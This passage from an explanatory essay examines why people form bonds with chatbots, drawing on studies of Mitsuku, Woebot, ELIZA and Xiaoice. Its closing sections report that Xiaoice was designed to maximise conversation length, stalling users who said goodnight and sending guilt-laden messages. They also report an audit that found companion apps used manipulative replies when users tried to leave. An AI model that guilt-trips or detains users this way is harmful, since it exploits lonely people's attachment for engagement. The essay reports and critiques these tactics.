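- self-disclosure
- the quality of the interaction
- intimacy
- empathy
- communicative competence, or how well the chatbot held up its side of the conversation

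The researchers also measured feelings of friendship, which were low. The social processes declined from one conversation to the next. Novelty helped the first conversation, but after that people found Mitsuku predictable and enjoyed talking to it less. Croes and Antheunis compared this with a standard model of human relationships, in which a bond weakens when the processes that sustain it decline.

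Lara and Barry had also complained that Julia repeated itself. A hand-written program has a fixed stock of replies, so users discover more of its limits with each conversation. This suggests that capability may matter more for sustaining a bond than for starting one. A friendly manner can be enough for a first conversation, but users will find it hard to stay interested by the seventh if the program forgets what it asked last week.

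Everyone in the study talked to the same chatbot, so we can't tell whether they were bored with Mitsuku or with repeating the task. Croes and Antheunis also measured friendship, not separation distress, so they could have missed a split between liking and wanting like the one in the British trial. But participants felt little friendship from the start, so probably few of them were becoming attached.

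### Why Woebot's users reported a bond

A much larger study seems to contradict them. Woebot was an app that used largely scripted conversations to teach techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. In *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021) compared bond scores from about 36,000 Woebot users with published scores for other forms of CBT.

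*Mental Health App Forms Bond with Users* (Pennic, 2021) reports that the company's announcement described users' bond with Woebot as "non-inferior" to the one between patients and human therapists, meaning that it was not worse by more than a set margin. Woebot also scored higher than other internet-based CBT programs. The bond did not differ meaningfully by age or gender.

All five researchers worked for Woebot Health, which is a reason for caution, but the study's design is a bigger problem. It included no patients seeing human therapists, so the researchers had to compare Woebot users with patients from other studies. Three features of the study may explain why Woebot seemed to succeed where Mitsuku failed.

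One difference between the studies is who took part. Woebot's users had looked for a mental health app, chosen this one and kept it long enough to answer a questionnaire. The survey probably missed anyone who deleted it after ten minutes. Croes and Antheunis recruited their participants and asked them to come back seven times, so their averages include people who would have dropped Mitsuku after the first day. *Can We Be Friends with GPT?* (2024) notes the same contradiction in the wider literature between laboratory studies of groups and studies of individuals using chatbots in ordinary life.

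The questionnaires also measured different things. According to Hackett's *Mental health chatbot does best when acknowledging it's not human*, Woebot's users completed the Working Alliance Inventory-Short Revised, which psychologists designed to measure how well a client and a therapist work together. Its bond items cover whether the client feels liked, respected, appreciated and cared about. A person can feel all of this about a good physiotherapist without thinking of her as a friend or being upset when the treatment ends. High scores on this scale are evidence of a working relationship, but they don't show that anyone sought Woebot out in distress or would have been sad to lose it, as attachment requires.

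Woebot users also answered earlier, within three to five days of starting, whereas the comparison studies measured the bond at two to six weeks. The announcement presented this as a sign that Woebot formed bonds unusually fast, but patients in the other studies might have given the same scores on day five. A single early measurement also cannot show whether the feeling lasted, which is what the Mitsuku study tested.

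The third difference is Woebot's purpose. Mitsuku had to respond to anything a bored student might type. Woebot could lead the conversation, offer an exercise and explain why it might help, so it needed to understand much less. Its users came with a problem and could leave with something useful. Darcy and colleagues report that some users volunteered that they found it easier to share feelings with something nonhuman because they felt less risk of shame or stigma.

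We can't tell from the data how much each of these mattered. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning similar people to a therapy script or open chat, asking both groups the same questions on the same days, and following up with those who quit. The two studies are compatible, because many people can find a scripted therapist supportive in the first week even if few want to be friends with a scripted social chatbot by the third.

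### Why the striking stories survive

Stories of attachment to SmarterChild may reflect survivorship bias, the mistake of judging only by the cases that remain visible. People who tried it twice and got bored had nothing to tell a journalist, but someone who had confided in it might remember it for decades.

Retellings can also embellish the stories. Wallace writes that secretaries at MIT spent hours revealing their problems to ELIZA, and that one was outraged when Weizenbaum told her he could read the logs. This version merges two incidents from Weizenbaum's accounts, the secretary's request for privacy and the objections to recording conversations, and adds the claim that the secretaries spent hours talking to the program.

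Even a rare reaction can produce enough moving stories for a documentary if a chatbot has millions of users. Many SmarterChild users had more than one screen name, so suppose its 8 million screen names belonged to 4 million people. Suppose also that 1 person in 10,000 became attached to it, and that 1 in 20 of those later described the experience in public. That makes 400 attached people and 20 public accounts. The 3,999,600 users who did not become attached would have left almost no trace.

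The table repeats the calculation for higher rates of attachment. Its last column gives the chance that a study of 118 people, the size of the Mitsuku study, would include at least one person who reacts this way.

| Share who become attached | Attached people among 4 million | Public stories, if 1 in 20 tells | Chance that a study of 118 includes at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 400 | 20 | 1% |
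| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 40,000 | 2,000 | 69% |

These rates are invented, and the real one is unknown. Still, they show why anecdotes and experiments about simple chatbots can disagree without either being wrong. A small study can describe the typical user but completely miss the rare one, who is more likely to appear in a collection of stories. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users, because it would mean tens of thousands of people.

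The bias can also make attachment look rarer than it was, because someone who loved a chatbot in 2002 may have been too embarrassed to tell anyone. A few unusual people can't explain Woebot's scores, since they would barely change an average of 36,000 users. Those scores were biased because people who disliked the app stopped using it before the scores were collected.

### What simple bots could elicit, in whom and for how long

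Simple chatbots reliably got people to play with them, test them and say things they might not have said to a person. Some users also confided in them, and when a chatbot followed a therapeutic script, many reported feeling respected and cared about. The record contains much less evidence that users missed a program when it was gone, and even less that they repeatedly turned to one for comfort.

The users who responded most strongly seem to have been looking for something before they started, whether help with their mood, a sexual partner or somebody to talk to after school. A newer experiment fits this pattern. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that using a chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships compared with a control group. But people with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see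 the chatbot as more humanlike, and people who saw it that way reported greater effects on their dealings with family and friends. The researchers could not assign that desire at random, so another trait associated with it may explain the result. Age and gender are less useful for identifying the users who respond most strongly, at least in Woebot's figures.

Most of these responses were short-lived, or nobody tracked them for long. Woebot's scores cover the first few days, Barry's courtship lasted under two weeks, and Mitsuku was losing its appeal by the second conversation. By contrast, the 25 Replika users interviewed for *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* described bonds that formed gradually over 12 weeks.

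Julien's tie to Julia is the clearest exception. When Foner asked Julia about Julien, it replied that it had first seen her character more than a year earlier and she had given it ten pennies in all. Julien knew Julia was a bot and had presumably heard most of its replies. She had also met it in a place full of other people, which none of the later programs could offer.

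## Why might simple conversation be enough?

Linda Julien missed Julia without mistaking it for a person, and Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy with a program she had watched him build. So deception can't fully explain why people respond to simple chatbots. Researchers have offered at least five other explanations. These explanations differ on how much a chatbot has to understand for people to respond to it, and so on how those responses are likely to change as chatbots improve.

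### People need not be fooled

In a Turing test, a judge chats by text and decides whether the partner is a person or a machine. Researchers have recently entered ELIZA in several of these tests, and it usually fails. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges took it for a human 22% of the time. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports the same rate for ELIZA after five-minute conversations, while judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time.

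Capability alone doesn't make a program seem human either. In the 2023 test, ELIZA narrowly beat the best version of GPT-3.5, a far more capable model, and GPT-4 scored from 6% to 50% depending on its instructions. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a later test in which judges talked to a person and a machine at the same time and had to pick the person. They picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character, but 36% of the time when it wasn't. ELIZA scored 23% and GPT-4o 21%.

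Turing-test judges are looking for a machine, so they are harder to fool than someone who used ELIZA in 1966 without knowing what it was. Weizenbaum met people who were hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human. But people can confide in a program that fails the test three times out of four, even when they know what it is. Believing that the partner is human may strengthen people's reactions without being necessary for them.

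### Automatic social responses

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, media researchers at Stanford University, argued in the 1990s that people respond socially to computers without deciding to. Human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures, mostly other humans, offered praise or answered back, so a computer that does something similar triggers the same response. Reeves and Nass believed that this happens to everyone, including people experienced with computers.

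Their best-known evidence is a 1994 experiment on politeness. A computer taught students some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Some students then rated the computer on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in another room. Those who used the same machine gave kinder ratings, just as people tend to be kinder about an interviewer's performance when the interviewer is the one asking. According to *Mobile Health Interventions*, the students later denied having been polite to the computer, as one would expect if the response was automatic. In a later review of such experiments, Nass and Moon rejected the explanation that people thought of computers as human.

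Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, applied the idea to confiding. Her computer asked people personal questions, including what they felt most guilty about. Reciprocity, in which the computer first offered some information about itself, made intimate answers more likely, and so did a gradual build-up from casual questions to intimate ones. Neither requires any understanding, since a programmer can write the computer's disclosures and fix the order of the questions in advance. Later results are less consistent. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes one chatbot that got users to share deeper thoughts over time by talking about itself, and another whose disclosures had no effect on intimacy.

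The politeness result also did not replicate in a later experiment. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the study with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands. In the original, 10 people rated a computer on that same machine and gave it an average of 5.6, while 10 others rated it on a different machine and gave it 4.5. Heyselaar's groups both averaged 5.7. She suspects that the original students were reacting to something new, because computers in the early 1990s rarely behaved socially. A follow-up preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, found the effect among people aged 43 to 51 but not among adults aged 18 to 29.

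Heyselaar acknowledges that her participants may instead have been polite on both computers, because people now expect computers to share data and may have assumed the first one would receive their ratings. Both average ratings are close to the polite group's in 1994, which fits this explanation. The computer in these experiments also never called itself "I" or used the participant's name, and chatbots often do both. People might therefore ignore a desktop computer that praises itself and still respond automatically to a chatbot.

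If Reeves and Nass are right, extra capability should do little to strengthen people's social responses once a program takes turns and asks questions. If Heyselaar is right, people who grow up with chatbots will respond to them less socially, however capable the chatbots become. Either way, being polite to a computer for half an hour is very different from missing it. Automatic responses could explain why people start talking to a chatbot as they would to a person, but not why a few people come to need it.

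### A listener who will not judge

Telling another person something shameful is risky because the listener may disapprove, repeat it to others or feel burdened by it. A program seems to remove these risks, and some of Woebot's users said this was one reason they found it easier to talk to.

People who confide also want someone to hear them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) applies a standard psychological model of intimacy to chatbots. In this model, closeness grows when a person reveals something and the reply makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. That feeling depends on how the person perceives the reply, so ELIZA's "I am sorry to hear you are depressed" could produce it even though the program didn't understand them.

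In 2018 Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner tested whether it matters who people think is replying. They told some participants they would chat with a person and others they would chat with a chatbot, but every partner was a person. Some participants talked about a concern and their feelings about it, while others described their schedule for the day. Ho reports in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that those who talked about their feelings came away in a better mood and more optimistic than those who described their schedules. They also felt better understood and warmer towards their partner. These benefits were just as large when people believed their partner was a chatbot.

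The researchers used human partners because the chatbots of the time could not respond well enough to emotional disclosures. Their experiment therefore shows that people can benefit from a good reply even if they think it came from a machine, but not that a weak chatbot would have helped them as much.

The result is also awkward for the idea that people open up to machines because they fear human judgement. If they do, the participants who expected a chatbot should have revealed more, but both groups revealed about the same amount. *Digital Confessions*, an experiment with 286 people, likewise found no difference in how intimate participants thought their disclosures to a chatbot or a person had been. Other studies point in opposite directions:

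- *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites research by Lucas and colleagues in which people were more willing to share personal information with an agent run by a machine than with one run by a person.
- PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes people opening up more to a chatbot with a human name and introduction, even when they suspected that it was a bot.

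Fear of judgement may matter mainly to people with something they are ashamed to say. Volunteers who discuss an everyday worry in an experiment may have little to fear from either a person or a chatbot.

A newer experiment found that it matters whether people believe their partner is an AI. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, used a 15-minute exercise in which strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. The 492 participants, all students, did this by text with either a person or a character generated by Google's PaLM 2, a language model already dated by 2026. When participants believed their partner was human, personal questions brought them closer to the AI characters than to the real people, apparently because the characters revealed more about themselves.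 Participants who believed their partner was an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close, but they still felt closer to it than at the start.

The researchers had collected every partner's answers in advance, so the participants grew closer to someone, or something, that could not react to anything they wrote. Personal questions and frank answers were enough to create that closeness in 15 minutes. Over several weeks, a person would presumably notice that the partner never responded to anything they said, as Mitsuku's users noticed its limits.

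More capable models should make people feel more heard, because their replies can address what a person said. But even a simple chatbot can let people talk without feeling judged, and a more capable one could make this harder. People may be less frank with a chatbot that remembers their confessions and seems clever enough to form an opinion of them.

### Users who do part of the work

Sherry Turkle noticed that people using ELIZA helped the program seem clever. A user who wants the conversation to go well can stick to remarks the program is likely to handle and find meaning in whatever comes back. This differs from the ELIZA effect because the user doesn't mistakenly believe that the program understands, just as a child can talk to a puppet without believing it is alive.

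Weizenbaum relied on this cooperation when he told users to talk to ELIZA as they would to a psychiatrist. Users of modern systems show signs of it too. Participants in the British trial credited warm models with remembering them even when the models had no memory of earlier sessions. Smith and colleagues use the term "dual consciousness" to describe people who know that a chatbot cannot care about them but still feel connected to it. They quote a Replika user who knew "in the back of my head" that the companion was an AI but still found that it brought genuine happiness.

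But many users test chatbots instead of cooperating with them. Teenagers tried to trick SmarterChild, and Lara became keen to talk to Julia again mainly to test it. Users may also cooperate because they already like a chatbot, since people make allowances for company they enjoy. Turkle's point is based on observation, not an experiment, and a transcript rarely shows whether someone was helping the program or just had something easy to say.

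A stronger model depends less on users playing along, so it could appeal to people who would never have done so with ELIZA. It also gives users less room to imagine who they are talking to. ELIZA had no opinions and no past, so a user could imagine any sort of listener behind its questions. A model that expresses views of its own can contradict what the user imagined. Smith and colleagues note that an out-of-place reply is especially jarring to people who have been suppressing their awareness of a chatbot's limits. If attachment depends on projection, better models might attract more people without producing stronger bonds.

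### Loneliness and the need to explain

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that isn't human. The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that people do this more when they lack company and when they need to explain or predict how something will behave. Human-like features also encourage it, because they bring to mind what people know about humans.

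Language is an especially strong cue. In *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, Reinecke points out that even babies who cannot yet speak treat communication as a sign that something can act for itself, and often rely on it more than on physical resemblance to people or animals. Adults can respond this way even without language. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving shapes and asked what had happened. All but one participant described the shapes as if they were alive, for example as fighting or trying to escape. A program that asks about your mother has far more in common with a person than those shapes do.

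Loneliness may make it harder to stop seeing a chatbot as human. Smith and colleagues propose that a chatbot first seems human automatically, and that the user then reflects that it is a machine, which weakens the sense of connection. Lonely people may skip the second step. This fits the earlier trial, in which people with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see a chatbot as more humanlike.

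People can receive emotional support from AI without deliberately seeking it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that the popular image of a lonely person turning to a companion app for comfort misrepresents how people come to receive that support. In a survey of 59 Replika users that Smith and colleagues cite, about half said they had started out of curiosity or an interest in technology, and only 24% said they wanted support for loneliness, though some people may not have wanted to admit to being lonely. The psychological theory also doesn't require anyone to seek comfort deliberately. For example, a lonely student might open a chatbot for help with an essay and stay to talk.

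A more serious problem is that anthropomorphism is far more common than attachment. In one study that Reinecke cites, 67% of participants attributed some conscious experience to ChatGPT, but nothing suggests that nearly that many of its users would be distressed to lose it. People can also become attached to a chatbot without anthropomorphizing it, as Julien did.

Greater capability could make people more or less likely to see a mind in a chatbot. A model that does surprising things is harder to explain as a mechanism, which should encourage people to see a mind in it, but familiarity should gradually reduce their need for an explanation. Loneliness is a characteristic of the user, so the people most open to ELIZA in 1966 should resemble the people most open to chatbots now.

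### Someone to rely on and to look after

Attachment theory holds that people in distress return to a partner who has comforted them before, and over time come to want that particular partner. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School applied the theory to chatbots in a May 2026 working paper. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises his argument that users of AI companions show all the signs of attachment, including treating the companion as a secure base. De Freitas calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they are always available, steadily affirming and unlikely to reject anyone.

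Some of his evidence comes from a study of 14 Replika users who had made the app part of routines such as lunch or going to bed. In another study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant felt less close to it than to the people in their lives. Capability doesn't easily explain this difference, because general-purpose assistants can usually do more than companion apps. But people who choose Replika often want a companion, so the difference may come from the users rather than from how the two systems converse. Khan and Blagrove also asked for evidence of whom people turn to under stress, which routines and closeness ratings don't provide.

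De Freitas adds that companions appear to need care. They act as if they have feelings, so users may feel responsible for them and guilty about leaving. An audit of five major companion platforms found that all of them sometimes used emotionally manipulative replies when a user was about to leave. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that people responded by staying longer and writing more, in some cases increasing their activity after saying goodbye by as much as 14-fold.

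A chatbot needs almost no capability to ask for care in this way. A rule-based program could recognise the word "bye" and print a line about how lonely it will be. But some users may have sent the extra messages because they were curious or annoyed, or because leaving seemed rude, so the messages don't prove that users felt responsible.

Attachment theory does little to explain why a person confides in ELIZA within minutes, because an attachment bond takes time to form. It better explains what happens later. Capability should matter when it makes a chatbot more dependable, for instance by helping it remember a bereavement or respond well to bad news, but skill at proving theorems should make no difference. An unreliable chatbot won't necessarily produce a weaker bond. De Freitas argues that a companion that responds inconsistently, for example after an abrupt update, can leave its users anxious.

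### Where the explanations disagree

Several of these processes could operate in the same person. Someone might respond automatically on the first day, confide because doing so feels safe, and become attached after a few months. Ho attributes her results to people's instinct to react to a computer as they would to a person.

The explanations differ over who should respond most strongly. If automatic responses were the main cause, most users should react similarly, but they don't. Lara avoided the chatbot Julia, while Julien missed it. Loneliness or a willingness to play along could explain such differences, but no one measured either in Julia's users.

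Reactions that depend on novelty or puzzlement should fade as people get used to the machine, whereas attachment should deepen with repeated comfort. Smith and colleagues cite a two-week study in which new Replika users talked for about 20 minutes on the first day but only about 10 minutes a day from the third day onward. This drop could reflect fading novelty, but it doesn't rule out growing attachment, because people can become more attached to a partner while talking to them less. A better test would track users' separation distress for months and compare those who sought comfort from the chatbot with those who used it for other things.

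The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict when a company replaces a chatbot with one that is just as warm and more capable. Automatic responses should transfer to the new system at once. People who wanted a safe listener should be pleased, provided they don't have to explain their lives again, and lonely people should accept the new chatbot if it seems equally human. People who had partly imagined the old character might need time to adjust. Only attachment theory clearly predicts grief, because the person wanted that particular partner.

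## What changed when designers aimed for longer conversations?

If attachment grows through repeated comfort, a company can try to design for it. Microsoft designed Xiaoice, launched in China on 29 May 2014, as a companion with which people would form long-term emotional connections. Shum and colleagues contrasted it with assistants such as Apple's Siri, which try to finish a task and end the conversation as quickly as possible. They wrote that a social chatbot should take its time and bring up new topics to keep people talking.

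To choose Xiaoice's character, the designers examined the conversations of millions of people. They set aside those who swore, bullied or made inappropriate requests, and found that most of the rest were young women. They therefore gave Xiaoice the persona of an 18-year-old girl who is reliable, affectionate, funny, and knowledgeable without showing off.

### How Xiaoice chose a reply

Zhou and colleagues follow one conversation through the system. A man tells Xiaoice that he is nervous about a singing competition at work. It encourages him and mentions its own idol, a singer called Ashin.

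At each turn, the empathetic computing module first interprets the man's message and mood. It replaces "him" with "Ashin" so the sentence makes sense on its own. Classifiers label the message's topic, intent, opinion and emotion, and the module adds stored details about the man, a quiet 25-year-old salesman who likes music. It also creates a second profile, for the reply, that combines Xiaoice's fixed persona with the attitude chosen for this turn, which is happy and positive.

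The dialogue manager keeps a record of the session and uses it to select which part of the system should answer. It sends ordinary text to core chat, which handles open conversation, and sends a photograph or a question about the weather to a specialised skill.

Core chat uses both profiles to collect possible replies from past conversations, from sentences in lectures and news articles, and from a neural network. The network combines the profiles into one list of numbers and uses it when choosing each word, so different people can get different answers to the same question. Researchers trained an early model of this kind on scripts from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. When asked "Do you love me?", it said yes to everyone, sometimes adding the person's name or a kiss.

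A ranking program picks Xiaoice's reply from several candidates. Its developers trained it on replies that people had scored from 0 to 2. A reply got a 0 if it was likely to end the conversation, a 1 if it was likely to keep it going, and a 2 if it was likely to delight the user and drive the conversation forward. For a user with a stomach ache, asking about drinking hot water scored 1, while "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" scored 2. Human judges gave 67% of replies a 0 when the neural network worked alone, 35% when the system only retrieved past replies, and 23% when it combined the two. Much of Xiaoice's appeal therefore came from reusing good replies, since its network was poor at writing new ones.

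By 2018 Xiaoice also had 230 skills, most of them hand-written for a particular purpose. One counted sheep with people who could not sleep. Another, "Comforting Me For 33 Days", started when the system detected that a user was extremely unhappy, and had run in more than 50 million sessions.

Xiaoice's topic manager watched for signs that a conversation was fading, such as a user typing "OK" or "I see". The man with the singing competition tells Xiaoice he is bored. It recommends a good sleep, and he says he is going to bed. Xiaoice replies that it will see its idol in its dreams. He asks about that, they go on to talk about a song, and Xiaoice promises to tell him about concert tickets. Zhou and colleagues present this as the system working properly, because it had detected that he was about to leave.

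### Treating conversation as a game scored by length

The designers described this as a Markov decision process, a standard way to model a series of choices. A program observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives at a new state. For Xiaoice, the state is the conversation so far and the two profiles. It chooses actions at two levels, first a skill and then a reply, and the user's response supplies the reward. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, earns the most reward in the long run.

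Zhou and colleagues defined that reward as expected conversation-turns per session (CPS). In the simplest version, every exchange earns one point, so the best policy is the one with the highest expected number of exchanges per session.

Under this rule, an exchange that helps a user counts the same as one in which the user complains that Xiaoice has misunderstood. Solving a problem quickly lowers the score. The designers knew that replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" could lengthen a conversation, and that useful skills could shorten it. They therefore averaged CPS over one to six months and also tracked the number of active users, reasoning that people would not return to an annoying chatbot. This guards against prolonging conversations with annoying replies, but it doesn't reveal when someone keeps returning to a chatbot that does them no good.

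The mathematics mainly guided the engineers. They wrote rules, trained separate components on labelled examples, and relied heavily on A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users. Xiaoice did not teach itself to prolong conversations. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet shown the value of running the whole system as a single decision process.

### What the numbers say about capability and warmth

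| Generation | Date | CPS | Active users | Some of the main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million | Text chat from stored replies |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million | More platforms; answers from Microsoft's search engine |
| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million | Images, voice, harder questions; launch in Japan |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million | Real-time vision; chat about music and films; launch in the US |
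| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million | Neural replies; two-way voice calls; launch in India and Indonesia |
| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million | New empathy models; control of household devices |

CPS rose most between the second and third generations, before Microsoft added the neural network or the new empathy models. It then stayed at 23 through both additions. Zhou and colleagues argue that these improvements offset the new task skills, which shorten conversations. They may be right, but the countries, platforms and users were changing too, so we can't determine from the table what each feature did.

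The A/B tests are more useful. The topic manager added 0.5 to core chat's CPS over a month. The neural network and the collection of lecture and news sentences together added another 0.5 in two weeks, mainly because Xiaoice had suitable replies for more messages. Comments on photographs doubled CPS in conversations that included images. The empathetic computing module made no significant difference to CPS in a test on the social network Weibo, although the number of active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months.

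Capability may have kept people talking longer, while warmth brought more of them in. If so, the designers' main measure did not capture the effect of the module they credited with strengthening emotional connections. The evidence is only suggestive, because the module also helped Xiaoice follow the conversation, which is a capability, and some of the tenfold growth may have had other causes.

Zhou and colleagues also compared Xiaoice's 23 with 14.6 for the latest Amazon Alexa systems, 1 to 3 for digital assistants, and 9 for conversations between people in their own study. A longer conversation is not necessarily a closer one. Two old friends can arrange dinner in three messages, and an assistant can do its job by setting an alarm in one exchange.

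The user numbers also need care because Zhou and colleagues counted subscribed users as active. Li Di led the project and later ran the company that Microsoft spun off to develop Xiaoice. He was still citing an average of 23 turns per conversation when Chen (2021) interviewed him, five years after the fourth generation reached that figure.

### Why an average of 23 can mislead

If a chatbot has three sessions lasting 4, 10 and 55 exchanges, its CPS is (4 + 10 + 55) ÷ 3 = 23, though two of the sessions are less than half that long. Sessions of 22, 23 and 24 exchanges would give the same CPS with no heavy user.

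CPS can also rise while most people lose interest. If the three sessions change to 2, 3 and 70 exchanges, the average rises to 25. If instead the person with the 4-exchange session stops using the chatbot, the average of the remaining two sessions is 32.5.

Xiaoice's longest text conversation in China lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 exchanges. Averaging it with 396 sessions of 5 exchanges each would give a CPS of exactly 23. Zhou and colleagues averaged over millions of users, so one record could not have noticeably raised their figure, but a small share of heavy users could have. They did not publish a median, which could have ruled this out.

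CPS also doesn't show who is attached. A widow might say good night to a chatbot every evening and be miserable without it, but her three-exchange conversations would lower the average.

The designers wrote that Xiaoice's "perfect" personality, impossible to find in a real person, might addict some users. They limited sessions to 30 minutes to force breaks, and said Xiaoice could suggest going to bed to someone starting a long conversation at 2 a.m. Li told Chen that Xiaoice was busiest from 11 p.m. to 1 a.m., which Li took as a sign that people need company.

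Individual conversations give better evidence of attachment than the averages do. In one that Zhou and colleagues published, a man spends his first session asking what Xiaoice can do. In the 71st, about two months later, he tells it that a woman has just turned him down. The designers say it had become his first choice whenever he needed someone to talk to. That would make Xiaoice a safe haven for him, but the designers chose the example and did not report how he felt without it.

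Zhou and colleagues present another conversation as an example of Xiaoice successfully comforting a user. A woman waiting for a late train writes that she is exhausted and says good night. Xiaoice answers, "But I am not sleepy yet." It soon suggests that they both go to sleep, but the conversation continues for more than thirty exchanges, covering her loneliness and her hopes for a boyfriend. Zhou and colleagues write that Xiaoice helped her regain her confidence. The conversation is friendly, but the transcript doesn't show how she felt the next day or whether sleep would have been better for her.

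### Three removals and a filter

Tencent, which owns the messaging services WeChat and QQ, removed Xiaoice three times, first within days of its launch. Microsoft had registered 100,000 accounts with the same name and picture, according to the South China Morning Post's *WeChat, Microsoft trade fire over 'killing' of chatbot*, and Zhou and colleagues report that the program entered 1.5 million group chats within 72 hours. WeChat deleted nearly all the accounts on 1 June 2014.

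The companies disagreed about the reason for the removal. Gao (2014) reports in *Microsoft cries 'murder' after suspension of Xiaobing robot* that Tencent accused the chatbot, known in Chinese as Xiaobing, of creating spam accounts and prompting people to add it to groups. Microsoft denied this and called the removal the "brutal murder" of an "innocent girl". Tencent also cited privacy, according to CodeGuru's *Microsoft's Announces the Return of Xiaobing Chatbot* (2014). The episode is weak evidence about attachment, because few users could have formed a bond in three days and the talk of murder came from Microsoft.

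In 2017 Tencent took Xiaoice and another company's chatbot, BabyQ, off QQ. Li and Jourdan (2017), in *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas*, report that Tencent confirmed the removals but would not explain them. The usual explanation is political remarks that appeared in screenshots and online posts, where Xiaoice said its dream was to go to America and BabyQ said it did not love the Communist Party. Microsoft had already confirmed to Fortune (2016) that it filtered "a range of topics" in Xiaoice's conversations. After the QQ removal, the WeChat version of Xiaoice told reporters who asked about Chinese politics that it was "too young to understand".

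Tencent removed Xiaoice from WeChat again in 2019. It said the chatbot had broken a rule for public accounts but didn't explain how. The South China Morning Post suggested that few people would miss Xiaoice because it was not very popular in China, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's figure of hundreds of millions of users. Some people objected to the removal. One Weibo user promised to wait until Xiaoice got out of jail and wrote, "you'll still be my wife after you're out". The user may have been grieving, joking about censorship, or both.

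The clearest complaints concerned a change to Xiaoice, not its absence. Li said on a podcast that his team had built "an enormous filter system", which made Xiaoice "dumber" and steered it away from some subjects, especially sex and politics. Sixth Tone's late-2020 feature *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China’s Lonely Men* describes long-term fans who felt betrayed and said the filter had harmed their relationships with Xiaoice. One man collected a long list of complaints from a fan group, where one member wanted Li to be told that the company had used fans to make Xiaoice smart and had profited from them. The member added, "Please don't take her away."

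Li's account of the filter is a company statement about its own product. The only evidence that the filter harmed relationships is what devoted fans told one reporter, and no one measured how many other users noticed the change. The complaints also don't show which of the two explanations for attachment is right, because the filter apparently both stopped Xiaoice from flirting, which changed its conversational form, and made it miss the point, which reduced its capability.

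The company kept selling intimacy after it added the filter. In August 2020 it began letting people design their own virtual partners, and Chen describes users collecting points and sharing tips for reaching the top "intimacy" level of three hearts. One student, Laura, said she had fallen in love with her virtual boyfriend and was struggling to break free, even though the chatbot changed the subject whenever she brought up her feelings or meeting in person. It took her months to accept that no real person was replying.

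Other users whom Sixth Tone interviewed had turned to Xiaoice in serious distress. One man credited it with stopping him from killing himself. These accounts fit the definition of attachment better than the CPS figures do, but reporters had sought out people with a story to tell. Microsoft's own publicity, such as *Much more than a chatbot* (Spencer, 2018), deserves even more caution. It describes fans who invited Xiaoice to dinner and ordered an extra meal in case it came. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* reports that Chinese users mourned other companies' virtual partners in 2026, when new rules led several firms to close their services.

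Xiaoice also sent users unprompted messages. A man who began using it at 16 told Sixth Tone that once, when he skipped their usual chat, it wrote, "Please message me when you're free. I'm very worried."

### When a companion resists goodbye

Newer companion apps make similar appeals when someone tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), the source of the 14-fold increase mentioned earlier, first measured how often people say goodbye to a chatbot before leaving. In three sets of conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%. The share was higher in longer conversations and exceeded half in some of the longest, so a company that responds to farewells will mostly reach its more engaged users.

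Next they tested six popular apps by sending 200 farewells to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said something like "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers judged whether the reply was manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something worth staying for or ignored the goodbye. The rates were:

- PolyBuzz: 59%
- Talkie: 57%
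- Replika: 31%
- Character.AI: 26.5%
- Chai: 13.5%
- Flourish, a wellness app: none

The headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish lowers it to 31%. Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave, but the audit doesn't show that the other companies intended these replies. On several of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may have been possessive because that was their role. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour came from developers' instructions, from training or from optimising for engagement.

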